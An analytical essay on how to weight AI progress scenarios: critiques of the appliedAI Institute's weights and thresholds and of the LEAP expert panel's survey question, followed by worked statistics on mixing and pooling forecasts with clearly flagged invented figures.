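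The web page, which links to a longer study, gives no formula for turning the signals into weights of 5%, 50% and 45%. Its reasons for the weights are that all four drivers show strong progress, the heads of AI companies expect rapid advances, and a continuation of the trend is "the most defensible baseline". For the low weight on a plateau, it adds that "no serious AI researcher predicts stagnation". This is weaker support than it sounds, because a researcher can think a plateau unlikely without ruling it out. The experts the OECD consulted agreed that a stall was plausible.

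The institute has a procedure for changing the weights. When one of eight listed "triggers" occurs, it reviews the evidence within two weeks, reassesses the driver, revises the probabilities, and publishes an explanation if they have changed by more than five percentage points. The institute does not state how much the probabilities should change in response to any trigger.

A rule would only require the institute to write down in advance how likely each trigger is under each projection. One trigger is a score above 90% on three tests of AI agents at once. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 were 5% in a plateau, 40% at the continued pace and 80% if progress accelerates. If the trigger occurred, multiplying each weight by its figure and rescaling the results to 100% would move the weights from 5, 50 and 45% to about 0.4, 36 and 64%. Readers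 could then dispute the inputs and check whether the institute had counted any evidence twice, which is a real risk because the software test SWE-bench Verified is listed under two drivers.

One trigger, which may already have been met, requires several AI laboratories to report that AI writes most of their research code. The appliedAI Institute's own signals include a report that AI generates most of the code at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Unless "research code" means something much narrower, the condition was met by August 2026.

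### Thresholds that fail

Some of the outlook's tests have numbers, which ought to make them easy to apply:

| Measure | Plateau | Continued Pace | Accelerated Pace | Reading on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles unlike those in training) | Below 50% | No figure | Near the human level of 100% | 84.6% |
| SWE-bench (repairing real software) | No figure | Approaching 90% | Above 95%, or above 90% | 79.2% |
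| Humanoid robots deployed per year | No figure | Over 50,000 by 2028 | Over 100,000, or over 50,000 | About 10,000 to 15,000 shipped in 2025 |

The double entries are contradictions within the outlook. A SWE-bench score of 92% is too low for the fastest projection as the outlook describes it, but according to the notes on the signals, the same score strongly indicates that projection. A year with 60,000 new robots would fit the definition of Continued Pace and also meet a trigger for Accelerated Pace. Both cases are plausible, since the institute expects scores of 90% by early 2027 and cites forecasts of more than 50,000 robots for 2026–2027.

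The ARC-AGI-2 threshold has a more serious problem because it has already been crossed. The plateau projection assumes that scores stay below 50%, but the best score on the institute's own page was 84.6% in August 2026. Later results can't lower the best score, so the condition can no longer be met by 2029.

If the threshold is a strict requirement, the plateau is impossible and its weight should be zero. Dividing its 5% between the other two projections in proportion to their weights would give Continued Pace about 53% and Accelerated Pace about 47%. But AI progress could still stop tomorrow, and the two remaining projections would not cover that outcome, so the set would no longer be exhaustive.

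If the threshold is only an illustration, the plateau scenario is still possible, because the main text defines a plateau as marginal improvement over "today's frontier models", and a halt at 84.6% would qualify. But then the threshold can't be used to identify a plateau, and a judge who applied it in 2029 would reach the wrong answer.

The institute could replace the threshold with one measured from a dated baseline, such as a gain of less than a stated amount over the best score of August 2026. ARC-AGI-2 would be a poor choice because only about 15 points are left to gain, so even rapid progress would soon look like a plateau. The institute would also have to re-estimate the 5% weight, because someone who gave a 5% chance to scores staying below 50% might give a quite different chance to progress stopping at the August 2026 level.

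## Should scenarios be given probabilities, and whose?

The appliedAI Institute gave its scenarios weights, but people who write scenarios have disagreed for decades about whether to do this. The best-known exchange, in 2001, was about climate change.

A year earlier, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 without assigning them probabilities. Climate models using these emissions projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100, and the IPCC did not say which part of that range was more likely.

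### The argument over weights

Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that governments cannot judge a danger without some idea of how likely it is. He argued that if experts give no probabilities, less expert readers will supply their own.

Such readers could reach quite different probabilities from the same information. One who spreads the probability evenly over the IPCC's range gets a 30% chance of more than 4.5°C. Another, who assumes that the middle of the range is most likely and that the probability falls in a straight line to zero at both ends, gets 17%.

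Readers of AI scenarios can also mistake "plausible" for "equally likely". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls all four of the OECD's scenarios plausible by 2030. A reader who made that mistake would give the scenario in which progress stalls a 25% probability. The appliedAI Institute gives 5% to its plateau scenario, which it defines somewhat differently from the OECD's stall.

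Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the IPCC's scenarios, replied to Schneider in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated experiments and measured frequencies, but nobody can rerun the twenty-first century, and emissions depend on choices people have yet to make. They feared that made-up expert probabilities would lead readers to dismiss the real uncertainty.

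Part of this objection holds only if a probability has to be a frequency, which a one-off event such as an AI surge by 2028 does not have. A probability can also express how strongly someone believes something, and a forecaster who states many such beliefs can be checked for calibration even if no event is repeated. The point about human choices is harder to answer, because a published forecast can change what happens. If a government reads that rapid progress has a 45% chance and restricts AI development in response, the 45% was already wrong when it was published. Forecasters can avoid this problem by assuming no new policy, as the British AI scenarios do, but the forecast is then conditional on that assumption.

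Planners in the Shell tradition object on more practical grounds that a manager who sees "5%" next to an unfamiliar scenario may stop reading. The appliedAI outlook shows how this could happen, since none of its three groups of policy measures is meant only for a plateau.

The Shell planners acknowledged that readers supply their own weights. Pierre Wack warned in *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids* (1985) that many managers who see three scenarios along a single line will take the middle one as the forecast. His remedy was to design the scenarios so that none looked like the middle one.

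The strongest reason to give scenarios probabilities is that some decisions can't be made without them. Suppose retraining workers now would cost €10 million and would save €100 million if AI adoption surged. On average, the programme pays for itself if the chance of a surge is above 10%. An official who refuses to name a probability still has to approve the programme or turn it down, and either choice implies a view on whether the chance is above 10%. Even a rough probability would help, because she doesn't need to know whether the chance is 20% or 30%.

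M. Granger Morgan and David Keith, in *Improving the way we think about projecting future emissions of greenhouse gases* (2008), side with Schneider on probabilities but also criticize scenarios. They argue that a detailed story describes one exact path among countless others, so its chance of coming true is practically zero, and only a range of outcomes can have a useful probability. They also argue that a few vivid stories make people overconfident, because futures that nobody has described are harder to imagine. They would rather have experts give probabilities for ranges of the quantity being projected.

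In 2024 Ben Bernanke, by contrast, advised the Bank of England to use more scenarios and fewer fan charts. But he objected to how the charts present uncertainty, so a central bank could accept his criticism and still weight its scenarios internally. Adrian and colleagues point out that when staff present a bad scenario, policymakers ask whether it calls for a response or a contingency plan, and the answer depends partly on how likely the scenario is. Adrian's group would rather fit the weights to a statistical forecast than set them by judgement.

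Much of this dispute comes from people using scenarios for different purposes. A workshop meant to broaden managers' thinking doesn't need weights, but a projection of the share of firms using AI at the end of 2028 does. Any single distribution made from several scenarios contains weights, even if the forecaster weights the scenarios equally without thinking about it. Publishing the weights is better, because others can then object to them.

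### How forecasters collect judged weights

The simplest method is to interview one expert at a time. People often find it hard to put a number on a belief, so the interviewer may ask the expert to choose between two bets. One pays €100 if adoption surges, and the other pays €100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 20 of them red. If she prefers the first bet, the interviewer replaces other balls with red ones until she has no preference. If that happens at 30 red balls, her weight for a surge is 0.3. A good interviewer also asks for reasons and checks that the expert's weights for all the scenarios add up to one.

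A single expert may be badly wrong, so forecasters often average the answers of a panel. In March 2017, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York began including the averaged probabilities of about 13 of its economists in its internal briefings. Averaging each scenario's weight is usually better than taking the median, because medians may not add up to 100%. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists and AI experts to weight a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI progress. The experts' medians were 30%, 50% and 10%, which add up to only 90%.

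In forecasting markets, people trade contracts on which scenario will happen. A contract might pay €1 if a surge happens, and if it trades at 20 cents, the market's probability of a surge is roughly 20%. On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, people enter probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines the forecasts and scores their accuracy. Both let people update their forecasts at any time, unlike a yearly survey. But both need a clear test of which scenario occurred.

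Markets can also overprice unlikely scenarios that are years away. Suppose a contract on a plateau trades at 5 cents, and a trader is sure the true chance is 2%. She can bet against a plateau for 95 cents and expect 98 cents back. That is a total gain of about 3%, and if she has to wait two years for it, she could probably earn more in a savings account. The price may therefore stay at 5 cents even though well-informed traders know it is too high.

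### LEAP's panel and its three scenarios

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its first three rounds in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The panel's 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. Members of the public also take part, as do "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. The institute ties part of the pay to accuracy, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

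Recruiting such a panel is difficult. The institute's lists for the four fields held about 4,000 names, and only about 7% of them completed a survey. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to make the panel resemble the original list in observable characteristics, and their main conclusions did not change. But reweighting can't correct for unrecorded differences. For example, AI enthusiasts may be more willing to answer surveys about AI.

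One question in the first round concerned three scenarios for the end of 2030:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI can handle about half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | AI can handle almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions to hard problems | Rapid advances that improve on existing technology | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
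| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people and without help | Do so anywhere in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing |

The scenarios describe capability, not adoption. An ability counts only if AI can do the task about as reliably as a professional and at a computing cost no higher than the professional's pay for the same time.

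Because nobody can measure "rapid progress" directly, the institute plans to ask the panel in December 2030 which scenario best matches the progress made by then. In 2025 it asked panelists to predict what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario. It can score these predictions against the vote and reward the accurate ones, which it could not do if it had only asked how likely each scenario was.

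The experts' average answers were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. In the first version of their paper, released on 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that progress would level off near the current state.

### Vote shares and probabilities

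A predicted share of the vote and a probability are different quantities. Let *p* be the probability that progress really is rapid, *a* the share of panelists who would vote "rapid" if it were, and *b* the share who would do so if it were not. A panelist's average expectation for the rapid vote is then

s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If she answers 23%, her belief about AI depends on how she expects her colleagues to vote. The figures for *a* and *b* below are invented:

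| "Rapid" vote if progress is rapid (*a*) | "Rapid" vote if it is not (*b*) | Chance of rapid progress (*p*) behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 80% | 15% | 12% |
| 80% | 23% | 0% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

In the fourth row, the panelist is certain that progress will not be rapid but expects 23% of the panel to think it was. The answer equals the panelist's probability of rapid progress only if the votes that "rapid" fails to get when progress is rapid are offset by the votes it gets when progress is not rapid.

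The equation also assumes a squared penalty, which makes the mean of her possible vote shares her best answer. Under an absolute penalty, her best answer in the third row would be the median, 15%, instead of 23%.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum raised this problem in November 2025 in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*. The critic compared the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. An honest forecaster would answer close to 0% or close to 100%, and neither number shows how likely they think an eruption is.

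The post began with a different complaint, that the slow scenario assumes too much progress. A panelist who expects AI to stand still has no scenario to choose, and reading about capable household robots under the heading "slow" may raise everyone's expectations. Metaculus forecasters did not expect such robots until mid-2032.

One of the paper's authors replied below the post, noting that such replies are not official positions of the institute. The author said that "best matching" already covers slower progress than the slow scenario and faster progress than the rapid one, but agreed that the paper should have included those words when it reported the results. More scenarios would have made a long survey longer. The author also said some people thought the slow scenario had already been achieved, so not everyone found it too ambitious.

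The author at first defended the word "probability" on the grounds that the panel's later verdict is a proxy for the truth. Research on the wisdom of crowds gives some support for this, but the author conceded that the paper had not made the reasoning clear.

The institute had changed its wording by 2 December 2025. The corrected paper says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, quoted the new wording for both figures that month, but copies of the uncorrected paper are still online.

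The institute could correct the report but not the answers it had already collected. The question came with more than two pages of scenario descriptions, and the researchers described it wrongly at first, so some panelists probably answered a different question from the one asked. At least one superforecaster has said publicly that he did. Nobody knows how many others did, so the 23% is hard to interpret even as a predicted vote share.

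The objection to the slow scenario is only partly convincing. It doesn't invalidate the vote, since a standstill would still be closest to "slow". But the 28% covers everything from no progress to eight-hour software jobs and working household robots, so the first version was wrong to call it the chance of a plateau. The 2030 vote may also be hard to interpret. Recent AI systems are already well past the slow scenario's eight hours on some software tasks. If household robots lag behind, panelists will have to decide whether software or robots matter more, just as a judge of the appliedAI projections would.

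### Better questions and different panels

LEAP has used clearer questions since then, and even its first survey contained one. Respondents directly gave the probability that AI would reach each of several levels of impact on society by 2040, from "technology of the month" upwards. The institute regards that question as too subjective to score, and offered prizes for well-argued explanations instead.

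The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a question that combines the two approaches. Forecasters estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. That event will either happen or not, so the institute can score the estimates. The question is still about what a panel will say, but a forecaster who expects a clear verdict can answer almost as if it were about AI itself.

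A survey could also ask how likely each scenario is and then how the panel would vote if it occurred. The second answer would supply *a* and *b* in the equation, so researchers could check whether a panelist's expected vote fits her stated probability.

The choice of panel may also matter. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between LEAP's four expert groups, few of them statistically significant. But the median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues gave the rapid scenario a 10% probability, while the median economist on LEAP gave it 20% in early 2026. The two surveys recruited people differently and ran at different times, and nobody has separated these effects.

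The averages also differ from the medians. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the economists' survey, respondents gave the rapid scenario 14% and the moderate one 47% on average. A newspaper could therefore justifiably report that economists see a 10%, 14% or 20% chance of rapid progress.

Even if experts agreed on the weights, most arguments about the economy would remain. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, and less about how soon it would arrive. On LEAP, about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, a split that an average weight does not show.

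### Biases in judged weights

Adding details to a story often makes it seem more likely, even though it can only become less likely, because more things have to happen. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One of the paper's experiments surveyed 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983. Another judged how likely the same event was together with a Russian invasion of Poland.

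The second group's average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47%, against 0.14% in the first group. It should have been lower, since the second group's event was a special case of the first group's. The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations. A second pair of questions had a similar result. Analysts gave a probability of 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, but 0.36% to the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

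These probabilities are tiny, and the experiment does not show how large the effect would be for a scenario with a 20% or 50% chance. But AI scenarios are usually much more detailed than a single sentence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the sceptics' complaint that a series of plausible steps can produce an implausible whole. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all ten happening is about 11%. Supporters reply that spelling out the steps forces critics to say which one they doubt.

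"Best match" questions like LEAP's avoid part of this problem, because a scenario can be the best match without coming true in every detail. But a panelist may still give the rapid scenario too much weight if details like its prize-winning novels make it convincing.

The number of scenarios also affects the weights. In five studies reported in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen asked people to assign probabilities to a list of possible outcomes. The probabilities changed when the researchers divided the same possibilities differently. People seemed to start by giving every item on the list an equal share and then adjust too little. The bias was smaller among people who knew the subject better, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

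A simple formula shows what this could do to a set of scenarios. Suppose that a forecaster really believes a surge has a 10% chance, but that the weight she reports lies halfway between her belief and an equal share. With *n* scenarios, one of them a surge, she reports

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × (100% / n)

She reports a 30% chance of a surge if the only options are "surge" and "no surge", 22% if there are three scenarios, and 15% if there are five. The factor of one half is invented and probably too large for an expert, but whoever draws up the list clearly has some influence on the answer. The middle scenario received 49% on LEAP and 50% from the appliedAI Institute, so neither figure comes from simply dividing by three. Those figures may reflect honest beliefs, or a tendency to favour the middle scenario, which Wack warned about.

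A related bias affects the weight people give to a residual scenario, "none of these". In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. People who saw a full list of causes gave "all other problems" 7.8%. The researchers then removed several causes from the list, which should have raised "all other problems" to 46.8%, but a different group who saw only the shorter list gave it 14%. Forecasters who ask people to weight a residual scenario should therefore expect the answer to be too low.

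Imagining scenarios can also raise their total probability. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock, also one of LEAP's authors, describes scenario exercises with experts on Canada and Japan. The experts considered different futures, such as Quebec leaving Canada, and the ways each might come about. The more ways they imagined, the more likely each future seemed, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one. Open-minded experts, who generally had better forecasting records, were more prone to this than experts who saw the world through one big theory.

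LEAP avoids impossible totals by requiring its percentages to add up to 100%, but the proportions can still be wrong. Suppose an expert starts with weights of 0.3 for a stall, 0.5 for the present pace and 0.2 for a surge, then reads a gripping account of a surge and raises its weight to 0.6. Her weights now add up to 1.4. Scaling them back to one gives about 0.21, 0.36 and 0.43, so the weight on a surge has more than doubled although she has learned nothing new about AI. A forecasting team can guard against this by having experts assign weights from short definitions before they read the full stories. It can also give part of the panel a set in which one scenario is split in two. If the two halves together get much more weight than the undivided scenario did, the weights depend on how the list is divided as well as on what the panel believes.

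## How do weighted scenarios become one projection?

A forecaster combines weighted scenarios by using the law of total probability. Suppose she wants the chance that at most 40% of US firms will be using AI at the end of 2028. If exactly one of her scenarios will occur, she can work out the chance of each scenario occurring together with a share of 40% or less, and add up the results. Each of these chances is the scenario's weight multiplied by the probability of such a share if that scenario occurs. For any value x, this gives

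F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x)

Here F(x) is the overall probability of a value of x or less, F₁(x) is the same probability if the first scenario occurs, and w₁ is that scenario's weight. The resulting distribution is called a mixture. The arithmetic works for any positive weights that sum to one, even if they do not meet the conditions for being probabilities.

The following example is invented. Its three scenarios differ in how fast AI capabilities progress, and each has its own estimate of the share of US firms using AI at the end of 2028:

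| Pace of capability progress | Weight | Mean share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.25 | 30% | 3 points |
| Continued | 0.50 | 38% | 4 points |
| Fast | 0.25 | 55% | 8 points |

The standard deviation measures how widely the possible values spread around the mean. On a bell curve, about two thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean.

### The mean and the spread

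The mean of the mixture is the weighted average of the scenarios' means:

μ = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + w₃μ₃ = 0.25 × 30 + 0.5 × 38 + 0.25 × 55 = 40.25%

The spread takes more work. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, has two parts:

σ² = (w₁σ₁² + w₂σ₂² + w₃σ₃²) + (w₁(μ₁ − μ)² + w₂(μ₂ − μ)² + w₃(μ₃ − μ)²)

The first bracket is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the forecaster knew which scenario would occur. The second is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which scenario will occur.

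| Pace | Within scenarios | Between scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.3 | 26.3 |
| Continued | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| Fast | 16.0 | 54.4 |
| Total | 26.3 | 83.2 |

The total variance is about 109, so the standard deviation is about 10.5 points, which is larger than in any single scenario. About three quarters of the variance lies between scenarios. Predicting adoption perfectly within each scenario would reduce the standard deviation to 9.1 points, while knowing which scenario will occur would typically reduce it to about 5. The forecaster would therefore do better to study the pace of progress than to refine her three estimates. When an institution publishes its scenarios only as single paths, the variance within scenarios is missing, so a mixture of them understates the uncertainty.

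*Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty* (Draper, 1995) made a similar split for a real forecast. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University brought together 43 economists and energy experts, who used ten economic models to forecast the price of oil under each of 12 scenarios. Their report concentrated on one "reference" scenario. Across the ten models, that scenario implied a price of about $39 a barrel in 1986, with a 90% range of $27 to $51, but the actual price was about $13.

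Draper gave the reference scenario a weight of 0.32 and each of the others 0.04 or 0.08. The variance of his mixture was 895, of which 354 came from differences between scenarios, 363 from differences between models within a scenario, and 178 from error in each model's own forecast. The experts had not estimated this last part, so he had to assume its size. The range of $27 to $51 had covered only the disagreement between models. Draper argues that decision makers who had seen the full mixture would have hedged much more.

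They might have, but the mixture did not do well either. Its 1% quantile was about $14, so it still gave almost no probability to a price as low as the actual one. Much of the added width was also at prices that were too high. One scenario, in which the oil exporters' cartel OPEC cuts production and buyers hardly reduce their consumption, had a mean price of $121. Its weight was only 0.04, but it accounted for nearly two thirds of the variance between scenarios.

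### The median and an 80% interval

The formulas for the mean and variance work for distributions of any shape, but quantiles depend on the shape. Assume that each scenario's estimate follows a bell curve. The forecaster then tries different values of x until F(x) reaches the probability she wants:

| Share of firms at or below | If slow | If continued | If fast | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 36.9% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
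| 38% | 99.6% | 50.0% | 1.7% | 50.3% |
| 57% | 100% | 100% | 59.9% | 90.0% |

With slightly finer steps, the 10% quantile is 29.0%, the median is 37.9% and the 90% quantile is 57.0%, so the 80% interval runs from 29% to 57%. A single bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would have given an interval of 27% to 54%. The intervals differ because the mixture has two peaks, a main one near 38% and a low one near 55%.

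The mixture's median differs from the weighted average of the scenarios' medians. Each scenario is a bell curve, so its median equals its mean, and the weighted average of the three medians is 40.25%, more than two points above the mixture's median. A median depends on how much probability lies on each side of it, and hardly at all on how far away that probability is. If the fast scenario's mean were 75% instead of 55%, the mixture's mean would rise by five points, but its median by less than a tenth of a point.

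Averaging the ends of the scenarios' 80% intervals is a worse mistake. It gives an interval of 34% to 46%, which contains only 46% of the mixture's probability, because averaging removes nearly all the uncertainty about which scenario will occur.

### Changing the weights

The next table keeps the three estimates and changes only the weights. The last row uses the weights that the appliedAI Institute gave its own three projections, although those projections cover a different period and use different definitions.

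| Weights (slow, continued, fast) | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | 80% interval | Chance of more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 40.3% | 37.9% | 10.5 | 29.0–57.0% | 18% |
| 0.35, 0.50, 0.15 | 37.8% | 36.0% | 9.3 | 28.2–51.6% | 11% |
| 0.15, 0.50, 0.35 | 42.8% | 39.9% | 11.0 | 30.5–59.5% | 26% |
| 0.05, 0.50, 0.45 | 45.3% | 42.2% | 10.9 | 33.1–61.1% | 33% |

Changing the weights most affects the chance that more than half of firms will be using AI. That chance is almost proportional to the fast scenario's weight, because such high adoption is almost impossible in the other two. Moving 0.10 of weight from fast to slow lowers the top of the interval by more than five percentage points, the median by about two, and the bottom by less than one. A planner who only needs the median can therefore use rough weights, but one preparing for very high adoption relies heavily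 on the fast scenario's weight.

None of these rows includes a residual scenario. In *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*, Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025) suggest estimating one with a "backstop", a widened average of the other scenarios' distributions. In the adoption example, a backstop with a weight of 0.1, a mean of 40.25% and a standard deviation of 15 points would raise the overall standard deviation only from 10.5 to 11.0 points. But the chance that the share ends below 25%, roughly its level in autumn 2026, would more than double, from 1.2% to about 2.6%.

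### When capability and adoption vary separately

So far the pace of capability progress has been the only driver. But firms may face high or low barriers to using AI, such as legal risk, old software or a lack of trained staff, at any pace of progress. With two drivers, the forecaster needs a weight for each combination. She can ask how likely each pace is, then how likely high barriers are at that pace, and multiply the two. The next table shows the resulting joint probabilities, also invented, with the mean share of firms using AI in brackets:

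| Pace | High barriers | Low barriers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.20 (29%) | 0.05 (34%) | 0.25 |
| Continued | 0.25 (35%) | 0.25 (41%) | 0.50 |
| Fast | 0.05 (43%) | 0.20 (58%) | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Fast progress and low barriers tend to occur together here, perhaps because more capable AI is easier to install and needs less supervision. The figures are consistent with the earlier example; in the fast row, for instance, the weighted average of 43% and 58% is still 55%. The spread within each cell is set so that every row also keeps its earlier standard deviation.

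A forecaster who treats the two drivers as independent would instead multiply the totals, giving fast progress with low barriers a probability of 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 when it should be 0.20.

| | Joint probabilities | Treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress with low barriers | 20% | 12.5% |
| Mean share | 40.25% | 39.5% |
| Standard deviation | 10.5 | 8.9 |
| Chance of more than 50% | 19% | 13% |

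(The 19% was 18% before, because the fast scenario now consists of two bell curves instead of one.)

The mean hardly changes, so a forecaster who checks only the mean would miss the error. The error is largest at the extremes, which occur only when both drivers push adoption in the same direction. Assuming independence can also make the projection too wide. If governments responded to fast progress with strict rules, fast progress and high barriers would tend to occur together. Swapping the two probabilities within the slow row and within the fast row represents this case, and gives a standard deviation of only 6.9 points.

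Draper's oil weights also contain a judgement of this kind. Added up across his scenarios, they imply a 16% chance that buyers hardly respond to prices and a 12% chance that OPEC production falls. If the two were independent, the probability of both would be 1.9%. He gave 4% to the combination, which is the $121 scenario that did so much to widen his mixture.

The British scenarios leave out the combination of fast progress and high barriers. In this example, that combination has a probability of only 0.05, but this is a fifth of the fast scenario's probability, and adoption is 15 points lower than with fast progress and low barriers.

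### Averaging scenarios and averaging forecasters

The same formula can average the distributions of several forecasters, but two forecasters who give 30% and 55% as their overall forecasts disagree with each other. Adrian and colleagues, by contrast, describe scenarios as "if–then" explorations that do not compete. The estimates of 30% for slow progress and 55% for fast progress can both be right, because each applies only if its scenario occurs.

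Two forecasters may disagree because each knows something the other doesn't. Ideally, they would pool their knowledge into one forecast sharper than either of theirs, but averaging their distributions does not achieve this. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) proves that when calibrated forecasts sometimes differ, their weighted average is too spread out.

Averaging calibrated forecasts that differ produces a distribution that is too wide. Each outcome can be converted to the probability that a forecaster had given to that value or a lower one. An outcome at her median gives 0.5, and one at her 90% quantile gives 0.9. Over many forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. For the averaged forecast, each probability is the weighted average of the individual forecasters' probabilities.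 High and low values partly cancel out, so the variance of these averages is less than 1/12, and too many outcomes land near the middle of the combined distribution.

Gneiting and Ranjan also ran a simulation in which three calibrated forecasters shared some information and each had one private piece of information. In 500 test cases, the variance was between 0.081 and 0.086 for the individual forecasters but 0.066 for their average. The average still scored better than the best individual, −1.92 to −1.99, on a measure that rewards giving a high probability density to the actual outcome. Narrowing each forecaster's distribution to about 78% of its width before averaging removed most of the excess spread and improved the score to −1.89.

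They estimated the 78% from another 500 cases with known outcomes, and nobody has a comparable record for AI adoption several years ahead. Forecasters are also often overconfident, so the extra width may help. Gneiting and Ranjan think this is one reason simple averages have done well in practice.

Their result applies to forecasts that are each calibrated across all futures. A forecast made only for slow progress is not meant to be, so the result is no objection to mixing scenarios. But many projections both mix scenarios and average rival forecasts. For example, each member of a panel may combine the scenarios into one distribution, and the organisers then average the members' distributions. That average may be too wide even if every member is calibrated.

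### Linear and logarithmic pooling

The weighted average used so far is called linear pooling. The main alternative, logarithmic pooling, raises each forecaster's probability to the power of her weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them so that they add up to one:

p(y) = c × p₁(y)^w₁ × p₂(y)^w₂ × … × pₙ(y)^wₙ

Here p(y) is the combined probability (or density) of y, and c is the rescaling factor. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example in which three equally trusted weather models estimate the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. Linear pooling gives 35%, and logarithmic pooling about 31%.

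The difference grows when one forecaster is nearly certain. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) combines forecasts of 0.1% and 50% with equal weights, which gives about 3% under logarithmic pooling and 25% under linear pooling. Because logarithmic pooling multiplies the forecasts, a single forecast of 0% makes the combined forecast 0%. This makes the method risky for a panel in which one member may have rounded a small probability down to zero.

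Logarithmic pooling has the advantage that a group gets the same result whether its members update on new evidence and then pool their forecasts, or pool first and then update (*LLM-Prior*, 2025). Linear pooling with fixed weights generally lacks this property. A scenario mixture avoids the problem if the forecaster also updates the weights, raising those of the scenarios that made the evidence more likely. Logarithmic pooling also combines several bell curves into one, which is convenient when forecasters broadly agree and there is no reason to expect two peaks.

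Logarithmic pooling gives absurd results for scenarios. If the forecaster pools the three adoption estimates this way, she gets a bell curve with a mean of 35.5% and a standard deviation of 4.0 points. The chance that more than half of firms will be using AI falls from 18% to about 0.01%, although she still gives a 25% probability to a scenario in which the mean share is 55%. Logarithmic pooling favours values that are plausible in every scenario, but only one scenario will occur. Linear pooling is therefore the right method for scenarios. For rival forecasters, the choice between the two methods depends on how much their information overlaps and how overconfident they are.

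### What a mixture can hide

If the forecaster publishes only the mean of 40.25%, her readers get a point forecast. Suppose a second forecaster believes that the present pace can't last and gives slow progress a weight of 0.59 and fast progress 0.41. With the same estimates for those two scenarios, the mean is again 40.25%.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40.25% | 40.25% |
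| Median | 37.9% | 33.1% |
| Standard deviation | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| Chance of landing within 4 points of the mean | 33% | 4% |

A firm that sells AI software might reasonably plan for about 40% if it trusts the first forecaster, but not if it trusts the second.

Even the full curve does not show which scenarios lie behind each value. In the first forecaster's mixture, a share of 45% is about twice as likely to come from continued progress as from fast progress, but readers cannot work that out from the combined curve alone. Draper recommends also giving them the separate distributions and their weights, so that they can judge whether the combination makes sense.

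## Can the weights be derived from a statistical forecast?

A forecaster usually chooses the weights first and calculates the combined distribution from them. She can also start with a separate unconditional forecast and find the weights that bring her combined scenarios closest to it. In 2025, Adrian and colleagues published a method for this called Scenario Synthesis, which they developed to connect central banks' scenarios with their statistical forecasts.

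The method starts with a baseline, a set of alternative scenarios and a reference distribution. The reference distribution must be an unconditional forecast of the same quantity, for the same date, as the scenarios. It can come from a statistical model, a survey or expert judgement, as long as it wasn't built from the scenarios.

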